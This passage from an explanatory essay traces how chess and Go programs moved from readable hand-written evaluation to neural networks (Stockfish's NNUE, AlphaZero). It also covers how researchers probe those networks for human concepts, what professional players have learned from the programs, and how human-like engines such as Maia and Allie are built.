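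Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, give a simpler account. The queen move scored highest at first, but its score dropped as the machine searched deeper and found Kasparov's compensation. After about 15 minutes, instead of the usual three, the machine found that the bishop move kept the extra material without this drawback. All of this was within the depth of its search. Later in the game, Deep Blue allowed Kasparov to force a draw by endless checks, because that line was slightly too long for it to search. Kasparov missed the draw too and resigned.

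This explanation covers both the brilliant move and the mistake, which Kasparov had found impossible to reconcile. It came from how the search had behaved, so a chess programmer could give it but Kasparov, who had only the moves, could not. Deep Blue's records could show which moves it had preferred, for how long and with what scores, but they contained no reasons such as "this stops Black's counterplay". Schaeffer and Plaat supplied that from their own knowledge of chess and of programs.

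IBM declined a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue. Ensmenger writes that the company never revealed the machine's inner workings to researchers' satisfaction, and he suggests that competition and prize money may have been partly responsible. Such secrecy is a separate obstacle from an unreadable design, and the next program to dominate computer chess was not kept secret in this way.

### Stockfish replaces its readable evaluation

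Anyone can read Stockfish's code, propose a change and see the result of the test that determines whether the developers accept it. In a typical test, volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the current version and the changed one, until the results show with enough confidence whether the change makes the engine stronger. Developers can also propose removing code, which requires only a test showing that the removal does not make the engine noticeably weaker. This rule favours simple code, and it allows developers to remove any piece of chess knowledge once the engine wins as many games without it.

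For its first twelve years Stockfish used an evaluation function of Shannon's type, with many more terms. A user could type the command "eval" and get a table that listed material, pawns, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) and space, each with a score for White and for Black. Here is an invented and simplified example, in pawns from White's side:

| Term | Score |
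|---|---|
| Material | +1.00 |
| Mobility | −0.35 |
| King safety | −0.80 |
| Passed pawns | +0.10 |
| Total | −0.05 |

A player can see from the table that White has an extra pawn, but White's king is in danger and the pieces have little room, so the position is about even. The table only partly explained the engine's move, because it described a single position, while the engine chose its move by searching through millions of others. Developers had also adjusted the weights to win games, so the weight for king safety did not necessarily match the importance a teacher would give it.

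In August 2020 the developers added a second evaluation, a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu had invented it for shogi programs. Its input is little more than the location of each piece. A move changes only one or two of these locations, so the program can update most of its previous calculation instead of repeating it, which makes the network fast enough for an engine that searches millions of positions. The network is still slower than the old function, but its more accurate evaluations more than make up for the lost speed.

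Stockfish's developers reported in their notes that adding the neural network gained more than 80 Elo points in their tests. An 80-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 61%, a very large step for an engine that was already among the strongest in the world. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official version with the network.

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation terms helped train the neural networks that replaced them. The first networks learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had scored by searching with the old evaluation. Some of what programmers had written about mobility and king safety probably survives in the networks' parameters, in a form that nobody can read. Later networks also learned from games of Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero.

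For three years Stockfish kept both evaluations, using the old one mainly when one side was far ahead in material and a quick, rough answer was good enough. In July 2023 the developers deleted the old one, saying that it had become unimportant for the engine's strength and made up roughly a quarter of the code they had to maintain. They had kept it partly because they hoped to use its terms as extra inputs for the network or the search, but this had not happened. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without it, and later releases such as Stockfish 17.1 (March 2025) also rely on networks alone for evaluation.

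The deletion made the engine weaker by about 2 Elo points, according to the developers, which lowers an expected score of 50% by about 0.3 percentage points. They accepted the loss to make the code simpler and easier to maintain, so even in this project the score was not the only consideration. But they did not mention the table's value to chess students among their reasons.

The "eval" command still works, but it prints different information. It shows the board with a value for each piece, which the program calculates by removing the piece and measuring how much the evaluation changes. It also splits the network's output into one part that mostly reflects material and another for everything else. A user can learn that a particular knight is worth more than usual, but has to work out whether that is because it attacks the king or because it blocks a pawn.

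| | Hand-written evaluation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Features that programmers chose and named | Mainly the location of each piece |
| Source of the weights | Programmers' estimates, adjusted through test games | Training on scored positions |
| What "eval" shows | A score for each named feature | A value for each piece and a total in two parts |
| Strength when the network arrived (2020) | Baseline | More than 80 Elo points higher |

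This is the clearest case so far of a readable component disappearing under selection for strength. Versions with and without it played each other, and the developers published the difference. They dropped the readable knowledge because by then it added almost no strength and still made work for them, not because they objected to it.

The figure of 80 points, however, measures the strength lost by playing with the old evaluation, which is more than the engine loses by showing it to people. Between 2020 and 2023, users could have the network choose the moves and still ask for the old table without weakening the engine. Users today can download an old version and run it beside the new one, but the table then describes an evaluation that the stronger engine did not make. It may be a helpful commentary where the two versions agree, but it gives reasons for the wrong assessment where they disagree,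 which is where the network gains its extra points.

### The case for computation

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, would regard this history as normal. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge.

Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computing. Over a few years, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. This helps at first and is satisfying. Over a longer period, far more computing power becomes available, but programs built around human knowledge tend to stop improving, and their complexity makes it harder to use the new machines. Simpler methods that can use the extra computing power overtake them. Sutton identifies two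 such methods, search and learning.

"The Bitter Lesson" by Rich Sutton starts with chess. He writes that most computer chess researchers were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov, because they had spent years on programs that used a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

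Sutton's position goes further than the view Michie called technomorphic, that machines should use whatever methods suit machines. Sutton thinks the contents of human minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should instead build programs that can discover them for themselves. On this view, McCarthy's favourite mechanisms were the wrong thing to program in, because if dividing a position into parts helps in Go, a learning system will find some way of doing it. McCarthy had said that explicit division was "absolutely necessary for Go", but the programs that later beat the best human players had no hand-written step for doing this.

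Deep Blue fits the lesson less neatly than Sutton's account implies. Between the match they lost and the match they won, its makers added some 1,600 hand-made features and roughly doubled its speed. Nobody ran the match with only one of the two changes, so the result does not show which mattered more. Stockfish better supports the part of the argument about learning. It gained its 80 points after a large amount of computation in training, with the same playing time. But people still designed its network to suit ordinary processors and the way chess pieces move.

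McCarthy could also claim to have been partly right in 1989, when he predicted that programs could search thousands or even millions of times more efficiently. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, though it did much more calculation on each one. The improvement came from learning, as Sutton would expect, and researchers again had to extract the system's knowledge afterwards.

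*The Bitter Lesson* is about what makes programs perform well. It gives good reasons to expect hand-written knowledge to disappear from the strongest systems, but it barely addresses whether people lose anything when this happens. Someone who accepts all of Sutton's history can still want a program that teaches, but would have to look for one among programs other than the tournament winners.

Chess players say they already get a great deal from engines that explain nothing. McCarthy noted in 1989 that at least one grandmaster was preparing for tournaments with a program, and predicted that players would come to depend on programs for analysis and training. At the 1997 match, the commentators used Fritz, a commercial engine, to check their ideas.

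Engines are well suited to checking because the player already has a specific question, such as whether a sacrifice fails, and the engine can show the line that refutes it. A stronger engine is better for this purpose because it misses fewer refutations, and the readable table of 2019 would not make up for missing them.

This benefit depends on what the player already knows. In 1997, Fritz's evaluation often differed greatly from that of the grandmasters on stage, particularly in the first game. When an engine and human players disagree, an expert can play through the engine's line, test alternatives and decide which of them missed something. A beginner has no analysis of their own to compare with the engine's evaluation, so they can only accept it.

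## What AlphaZero and Go programs know, and what people have learned from them

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. DeepMind later developed AlphaGo's methods into AlphaZero.

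The second game became famous for AlphaGo's move 37. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalling the move. It was a shoulder hit, which Go players learn from a young age to play only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players wondered whether the person placing the stones for the program had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

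AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. This figure measures how unusual the move was but doesn't explain why it was worth playing. People found the reasons afterwards by studying the game, and Silver says the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that, after his defeat, Ke Jie said "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

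Silver says that during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero discovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It cannot have copied them, because it never saw a human game. It then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that nobody knew, which professionals now study.

A sequence of moves shows only what to play. Researchers had to examine the network to find out whether such a program also represents general ideas, and they did this most thoroughly with AlphaZero in chess.

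### Looking for human ideas in AlphaZero's network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for concepts that chess players use. The network processes a position in 20 successive layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into new, unlabeled numbers called activations. Each layer produces 16,384 of them, according to an earlier version of the paper (2021).

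For the search, a concept was any rule that gives each position a number. A simple one returns 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 if it doesn't. More complicated ones, such as mobility, king safety and threats, came ready-made from the hand-written evaluation of an old version, Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own. The method, called probing, works as follows:

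1. Take up to 100,000 positions from human games and calculate the concept's value in each.
2. Feed the positions to the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, g(**z**) = **w** · **z** + b, so that its result comes as close as possible to the concept's value. A penalty on large weights makes the probe rely on few activations.
4. Test the probe on 30,000 other positions.
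5. Repeat for every layer, and for copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

In an invented example with only three activations, a probe for mobility has weights of 0, 2 and −1, and b = 0. If a position produces the activations 0.7, 1.5 and 0.4, the probe predicts a mobility of 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6. For yes-or-no concepts, another function turns the sum into a probability.

The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept from the arrangement of the pieces, and its success would then show nothing about AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw description of the board and to a network with random parameters. If a probe does badly on both but well on the trained network, training has made the concept easier to extract.

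For many concepts, probes did poorly for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then improved quickly. In the trained network, their accuracy usually rose through the early layers and levelled off at about the tenth. The concepts tested included whether the side to move is in check, can capture the enemy queen, or faces checkmate on the next move.

In a second analysis, McGrath and colleagues tested how well human concepts predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position. They first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights that best predicted the evaluation were close to the piece values in chess books. AlphaZero had learned these values from the results of its own games. When the researchers used broader concepts, they found that material became important first, and king safety, threats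 and mobility later, mostly after 32,000 steps.

Before he saw the study's other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared versions of AlphaZero by watching them play each other. In his judgement, the version from step 16,000 valued material crudely, and the one from step 32,000 valued it soundly. The version from step 64,000 assessed king safety better, and by step 128,000 the program predicted much more reliably which attacks would work. The order in which he saw these skills appear broadly matches that of the statistical analysis, which makes it less likely that the probes' results are an artefact of the method.

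### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can show that a concept is readable from a network's activations, but the network may not use it. In the study, Stockfish's score for imbalance, which concerns the combination of pieces each side has, could be predicted from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last of the 20. The score also contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's evaluation, so the network probably made little direct use of this information.

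To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to look at its behaviour as well. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combined probes with tests of behaviour for a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme, and found a direction in AlphaZero's activations that corresponded to each theme. When they pushed the activations slightly in that direction, the network solved more of the puzzles on that theme. The gain was largest for the directions that had done best in an earlier accuracy test. This is better evidence than a probe alone that the network uses these concepts.

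A poor match between a probe and a human concept can mean that the network has learned something slightly different and more useful to it. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation didn't need to allow for this because its search always follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one, so its network apparently learned to look a little way ahead.

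Something similar may explain why the match with Stockfish's score for threats grew during training and then declined as AlphaZero became stronger. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that groups activations without human labels, and most of the groups it found in the later layers remain unexplained.

AlphaZero's preferences also depend partly on chance, which makes it harder to learn from. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the copies in a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez. Many experts today consider Black's two main replies equally good. Two copies gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply 86% to 89%. A student who consulted only one copy could easily mistake its preference for a discovery about chess.

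### Finding a concept that nobody has named

Probing can only find ideas that people already have, because someone must first write a rule for the concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the journal version of the 2023 preprint.

They first checked whether there was anything to look for. They fed the network 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, then counted the independent directions in which its activations varied. In layer 19, the human games produced 7,857 such directions and AlphaZero's games 8,269. The raw positions showed no such gap (730 and 728), so more varied board positions in AlphaZero's games don't explain the difference. The count is only a rough measure of the number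 of ideas, because a direction may not correspond to an idea.

The search for individual concepts had five steps:

1. **Choose difficult positions.** Schut and colleagues compared two late versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, and kept positions in which the two preferred different moves. Whatever separates the versions in these positions is something the program learned late.
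2. **Contrast good and bad plans.** AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction **v** such that, at each step t of the line, **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻, where **z**⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and **z**⁻ for those along a rejected one. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that satisfy the conditions, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most entries to zero.
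3. **Find more examples.** They searched for other positions in which the same direction separates the preferred line from a rejected one. These positions, called prototypes, are the only form in which a person ever sees the concept.
4. **Teach another network.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It trained on some of the prototypes and took a test on the rest. For comparison, another student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
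5. **Check for novelty.** They tried to rebuild the direction **v** out of the main directions found in human games, and then out of the main directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used.

As an invented example of step 2, suppose there are only two activations, with values (1, 3) at some point on the preferred line and (2, 1) at the same point on the rejected one. The direction (0, 1) gives 3 for the first and 1 for the second, so it separates them using only the second activation. The real calculation does the same with thousands of activations and many points along each line.

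Step 4 removed 97.6% of the candidates and step 5 removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000. Students that trained on the surviving concepts learned much faster than students that trained on random positions. AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 further training steps to reach the same level on a concept by self-play.

The test with student networks is the most convincing part of the method because it includes a comparison group and positions the student had not seen. But a student network is an earlier version of its teacher with the same structure, so a lesson that works for it may not work for a person. The novelty test compares human games and AlphaZero's games as AlphaZero's network represents them, but a direction that is rare in human games could still be a familiar idea in an unusual setting. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly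 subjective, and more so without a description of the concept in words.

### Four grandmasters and their scores

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They thank the players by name in the preprint, but the published scores are anonymous.

Each player first solved puzzles made from the prototypes of three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. In the second phase, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

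| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Published gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The figures in the last row are inconsistent. A final score of 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9 percentage points, but the published gain is 6. That fits the final score in the preprint, which is 44%, or 7 out of 16. Either way, the four players together went from 13 correct answers to 24.

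All four players improved, and the puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the lesson, so the later ones were not systematically easier. Still, the fourth player's gain was only one puzzle. Counted by concept, scores rose on 8 of the 13, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 whole-number results with this pattern have a standard error of at least 0.3 when calculated in the usual way. The size of the gain is therefore much less certain than reported.

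The experiment also had no human control group. The student networks had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before taking the final test. The players may have learned only that the solutions were strange, slow moves, and started looking for those. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that top players search for unusual ideas anyway. The first player's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that even top players may not have been looking for the kind of idea found in AlphaZero's play.

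Other features of the test could have hidden some learning. In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose a different one, which counted as wrong. They also had limited time and could not play moves against the program to see its replies. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and the numbers support no more than that. The experiment measured agreement with AlphaZero in selected positions, so it does not show whether any of the players became stronger at chess.

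One puzzle gives an idea of what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6. The bishop would then retreat to e3. This takes White an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one line White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works because the pawn has moved and would otherwise leave White losing.

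The researchers and the grandmaster gave this explanation of the move, while AlphaZero supplied the line of play. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king, and Schut and colleagues admit that the link between the two puzzles isn't immediately clear. They describe the concept as using tactical threats to reach strategic goals while improving the placement of the pieces, but warn that this description may not capture it. The player who studied the concept improved from a score of 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. That player learned only from examples, whereas some more recent projects use language models to put engine analysis into words.

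### Go players after 2016

Far more people have learned from such programs outside the laboratory. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said the match made him realise he had to study Go more. Strong Go programs became publicly available in 2017, and professionals could study with them every day.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the effect using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a program far stronger than any person in normal play, although researchers have found a strategy that defeats it. KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the best move it could find. The smaller the difference, the better they rated the professional's move.

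The quality of human play had changed little for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's victory and the release of the first strong programs. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in their data contained. After 2016 this move tended to come sooner, even though the stock of known sequences grows every year, which should push the first new move later.

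New moves also became better. The figures below come from the study's statistical model, which adjusts for the player and the move number. They use the study's index of quality to compare each kind of move with familiar moves played before superhuman programs arrived.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar move | 0 | +0.60 |
| New move | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before the programs arrived, a professional who left the known paths usually paid for it. Afterwards the penalty almost disappeared.

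Other things also changed in those years, so a change over time does not prove that the programs caused it. Another study by Shin and colleagues, summarised in *Computers and chess masters*, offers a better comparison. Professionals serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

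Later data show that the habit has lasted. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* covers games up to 2024, including 31,559 that people played after AlphaGo's victory, and describes the programs as ubiquitous in serious study, for both teaching and reviewing games.

Chess players had learned from computers much weaker than AlphaZero. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka studied the spread of chess computers in *Training with AI* (2023) and concluded that the computers helped players improve by standing in for scarce human training partners. But players who trained with computers did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes.

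Practice against an opponent requires no explanation, so programs offered this benefit even when they could only output moves. The limitation Gaessler and Piezunka found may also apply to AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learned by playing an equal opponent, while human players sometimes choose a slightly worse move because it gives their opponent harder problems.

### Copying a move and understanding it

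A professional could score better on KataGo's scale just by memorising a program's moves, and some copying certainly takes place. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human games and counted how often a program similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as the person. Agreement had already been rising, and it rose steeply after 2017. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) quotes a professional player of the video game *Dota 2*, who said that he and others now copied the style of OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players, and wondered why nobody had played that way before.

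Shin and colleagues tested whether memorising could account for the whole improvement in Go:

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice. When Shin and colleagues left these out, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement.
- By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so a player can't have memorised the best reply to the whole position. Quality improved in moves 21 to 50 as well.
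- If a player has learned a sequence by heart, an opponent can break it by choosing an inferior move. Replies to such moves also improved.

These tests make it unlikely that players are only reciting whole openings, but they are less effective at detecting other kinds of copying. Much of Go takes place in separate areas of the board, so a player can reproduce a corner sequence learned from a program while the rest of the board differs from any earlier game. The tests would count this as a new position. A player may also have memorised a program's second choice, or the first choice of a program other than KataGo, and the first test would count that move as the player's own.

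A person who understands an idea should be able to use it in a new position and give a reason for it. The grandmaster experiment tested the first directly, and the players' comments give some evidence about the second. After seeing AlphaZero move its bishop to g5, one grandmaster wrote that the move was clever because it provoked Black into moving a pawn to h6, which made one of Black's plans less effective and gave White a target for a later pawn advance. AlphaZero's line contained none of these reasons. The grandmaster worked them out from the moves, using concepts that chess players already share.

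In the first phase of the experiment, one player found AlphaZero's pawn advance and grasped the general plan, but missed how the queen would support it. Scoring only the moves would have counted this answer as fully correct. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the player rejected AlphaZero's move because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had not learned the concept.

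### The price of getting the knowledge out

AlphaZero is an example of a system that has knowledge but cannot express it. It outputs only moves and numbers, but its network contains patterns that match human concepts, and some of what it has learned can be passed on to other networks and perhaps to grandmasters. The evidence is strong for concepts people already know, but for new concepts it depends on a few dozen puzzles and an indirect measure of novelty.

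Recovering this knowledge doesn't weaken AlphaZero's play, because probes read the network's activations without changing its parameters. Stockfish, by contrast, would lose strength if it played with its old readable evaluation. But researchers had to design the search for AlphaZero's concepts and discard more than 98% of what it found, and some of the best players in the world had to spend hours on the rest. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, so outsiders can't repeat the work on the same network, although they could try it on Leela Chess Zero.

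Games also make this kind of learning unusually easy. A Go professional who doesn't understand a program's move can try it in a practice game and see what happens. Andrulis and colleagues write about strategic decisions in business and other practical fields, where a realistic trial is often impossible and an expert has to decide in advance whether to trust a surprising plan. They argue that existing methods for explaining AI systems rely on the expert already being able to recognise the right action. Experts seeing move 37 for the first time could not recognise it as the right move.

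## Strong game programs as partners for people

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas did so after the program had finished calculating its moves. A training opponent, teammate or adviser has to help during the task, so its choices have to suit what the person will do next. The strongest program is often not the best at this. Chess offers the most data, because people have played billions of recorded games online, but the clearest failures come from games that a person and a program have to win together.

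### Chess programs that play like people

An opponent that always wins is of little use for practice, so chess websites offer weakened engines, usually made by limiting how far the engine searches. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether an engine weakened this way plays like a weaker person. They took positions from Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating is about 1525, and sorted them by the players' ratings into nine bands from 1100 to 1900. In each position, they compared the engine's move with the person's. They left out the first five moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

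Stockfish matched the human player's move in 33% to 41% of positions. Reducing its search depth made it weaker but did not make its moves more human. The strongest version tested was the best at predicting the moves of even fairly weak players. Leela Chess Zero, the open project modelled on AlphaZero, matched at most 46% of human moves, and each version predicted strong and weak players about equally well.

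Stockfish still used a readable, hand-written evaluation at the time, yet its moves were less like a person's than those of Leela, which used a neural network. A readable evaluation therefore doesn't guarantee humanlike play.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which uses a network of AlphaZero's type but learns to predict the move a person made instead of learning the best move from self-play. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by players in one rating band. Maia plays the move its network considers most likely and does not search, because even a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. It predicted at most 52.9% of players' moves, and each version was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from. The lowest accuracy, 46%, came from using the 1900 version to predict the moves of players rated 1100, and it equalled the best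 result of any conventional engine.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that Maia's nine versions were less suitable for teaching because they had been trained separately. They might predict that players at one level would find the right move, players at the next would blunder, and players above them would find it again. A student could not use such predictions to plan how to improve. Maia-2 is a single network that receives both players' ratings along with the position. In 27% of a sample of positions, the probability Maia-2 gave to the correct move never fell as the rating rose, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

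*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. Allie treats a game as a language model treats text, with moves in place of words. It searches each position in proportion to the predicted thinking time, so if it predicts that a person would spend six times as long on one position as on another, it examines six times as many lines there.

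Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The gap between a program's estimated rating and its opponents' ratings, averaged across groups of opponents, was 49 Elo points for Allie with this variable search, 80 with a fixed amount of search, 127 with no search and 146 for Maia. Against players rated 2500, the version without search performed like a 2136-rated player, and the version with variable search like a 2528-rated one. Search had made Maia's play less human, but strong players calculate, so a program that imitates them has to calculate too.

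Players praised Allie for making human mistakes rather than the absurd ones that weakened engines make. They also complained that it blundered late in games and thought too long when only one move was reasonable. They knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced both the praise and the complaints.

The newest program in the series is Maia-3, from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*. They compared it with its predecessors on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes:

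| Program | Year | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie without search | 2024 | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 2024 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

The figures cannot approach 100%, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the measure for checking only the program's first choice and so missing the natural variety of human play. *UniMaia* (2026) also reports the probability a program assigned to the move the person played, which gives some credit for a close second choice.

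Another weakness is that Maia's training data leaves out moves made in the last seconds of a game, when people play worst. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two versions of one network on games that included such moves, and gave only one of them the clock times. In positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the version with the clock on 11.4%, and the version without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the first version a false clock time with plenty left, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%. A training partner that ignores the clock is therefore too strong in time trouble, when people need practice against realistic mistakes.

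Monroe and colleagues also used their design to train a network on Leela's self-play games. With this network, Leela played more than 100 Elo points stronger than with an older network of similar size. They conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. The evidence supports this conclusion for the network's design, but Maia-3 and the new Leela are separate networks with separate training targets, so the result does not show that one program can have both qualities.

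### Sharing a game with a weaker player

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) asked in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* whether a program can play strongly and still leave positions that a weak partner can handle. In both of their game formats, a strong program, the senior, and a weak one, the junior, play on the same side.

- **Tag team.** Before each move, a coin toss decides whether the senior or the junior makes it. They cannot consult each other.
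- **Hand and brain.** The senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chooses which knight to move and where. People play this format too. Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster, has said that he often picks a slightly worse piece because it suits his weaker partner better.

The junior was the version of Maia trained on games by players rated 1100, who are stronger than only about a fifth of Lichess players. The opposing team paired the same junior with Leela, which played at a rating of about 3050 in this setup.

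Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of senior. The "tree" agent searches ahead using Maia's predictions, so it plans as if everyone plays like Maia. The "expector" agent simulates the next two half-moves for each possible result of the coin tosses and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. The "attuned" agent starts as a copy of Leela's network and trains further on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

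In an invented example, move X gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the senior makes its next move, but only 40% if the junior does, because the follow-up is hard to find. Move Y gives 70% and 66%. A conventional engine plays X because it chooses moves as if it will make all of them itself. The expector averages over the coin toss, which gives 60% for X and 68% for Y, so it plays Y.

The table gives each agent's score against Leela, counting a draw as half a win:

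| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, one against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia as senior | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The ranges appear because Hamade and colleagues print slightly different figures for those two results in different places.

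All three agents beat Leela in shared play and lost heavily to it in ordinary chess. A score of 14% corresponds to a rating more than 300 Elo points lower. Maia was weaker still and did very badly as a senior, so weakness alone does not explain the agents' success. In tag-team games, the expector's own moves lost 0.21 percentage points more winning chance per move than Leela's did. But its junior's moves lost 0.84 points less than those of Leela's junior, which more than made up the difference.

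Some of this gain came from setting traps for the other team's junior. Hamade and colleagues tested one version of the expector designed only to trick the opposing junior and another designed only to help its own. The first scored 62.5% and the second 57%, so helping alone was enough to beat Leela. Both skills are useful in a teammate in a contest, but a teacher needs only the ability to help.

The agents' scores also depended on which partner they had. The tree agent designed for the weaker Maia scored 41.5% when both teams' juniors were the version trained on 1900-rated players, apparently because those juniors did not fall for its traps. Paired with a weakened Stockfish about as strong as the original junior, the expector and the attuned agent each scored 44%. But an expector that used a general Maia model had a median score of 53.3% with models of 23 individual players, so it did not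 need an exact copy of its partner. Every partner in the study was a program, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to later work.

### Private conventions in cooperative games

In chess, a program that plans for its opponent's best reply is safe if the opponent plays worse than expected. This is not true when the other player is a partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues made this point in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which studies a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put onions into a pot, wait for the soup, fill a dish and deliver it, in a kitchen so small that they can block each other.

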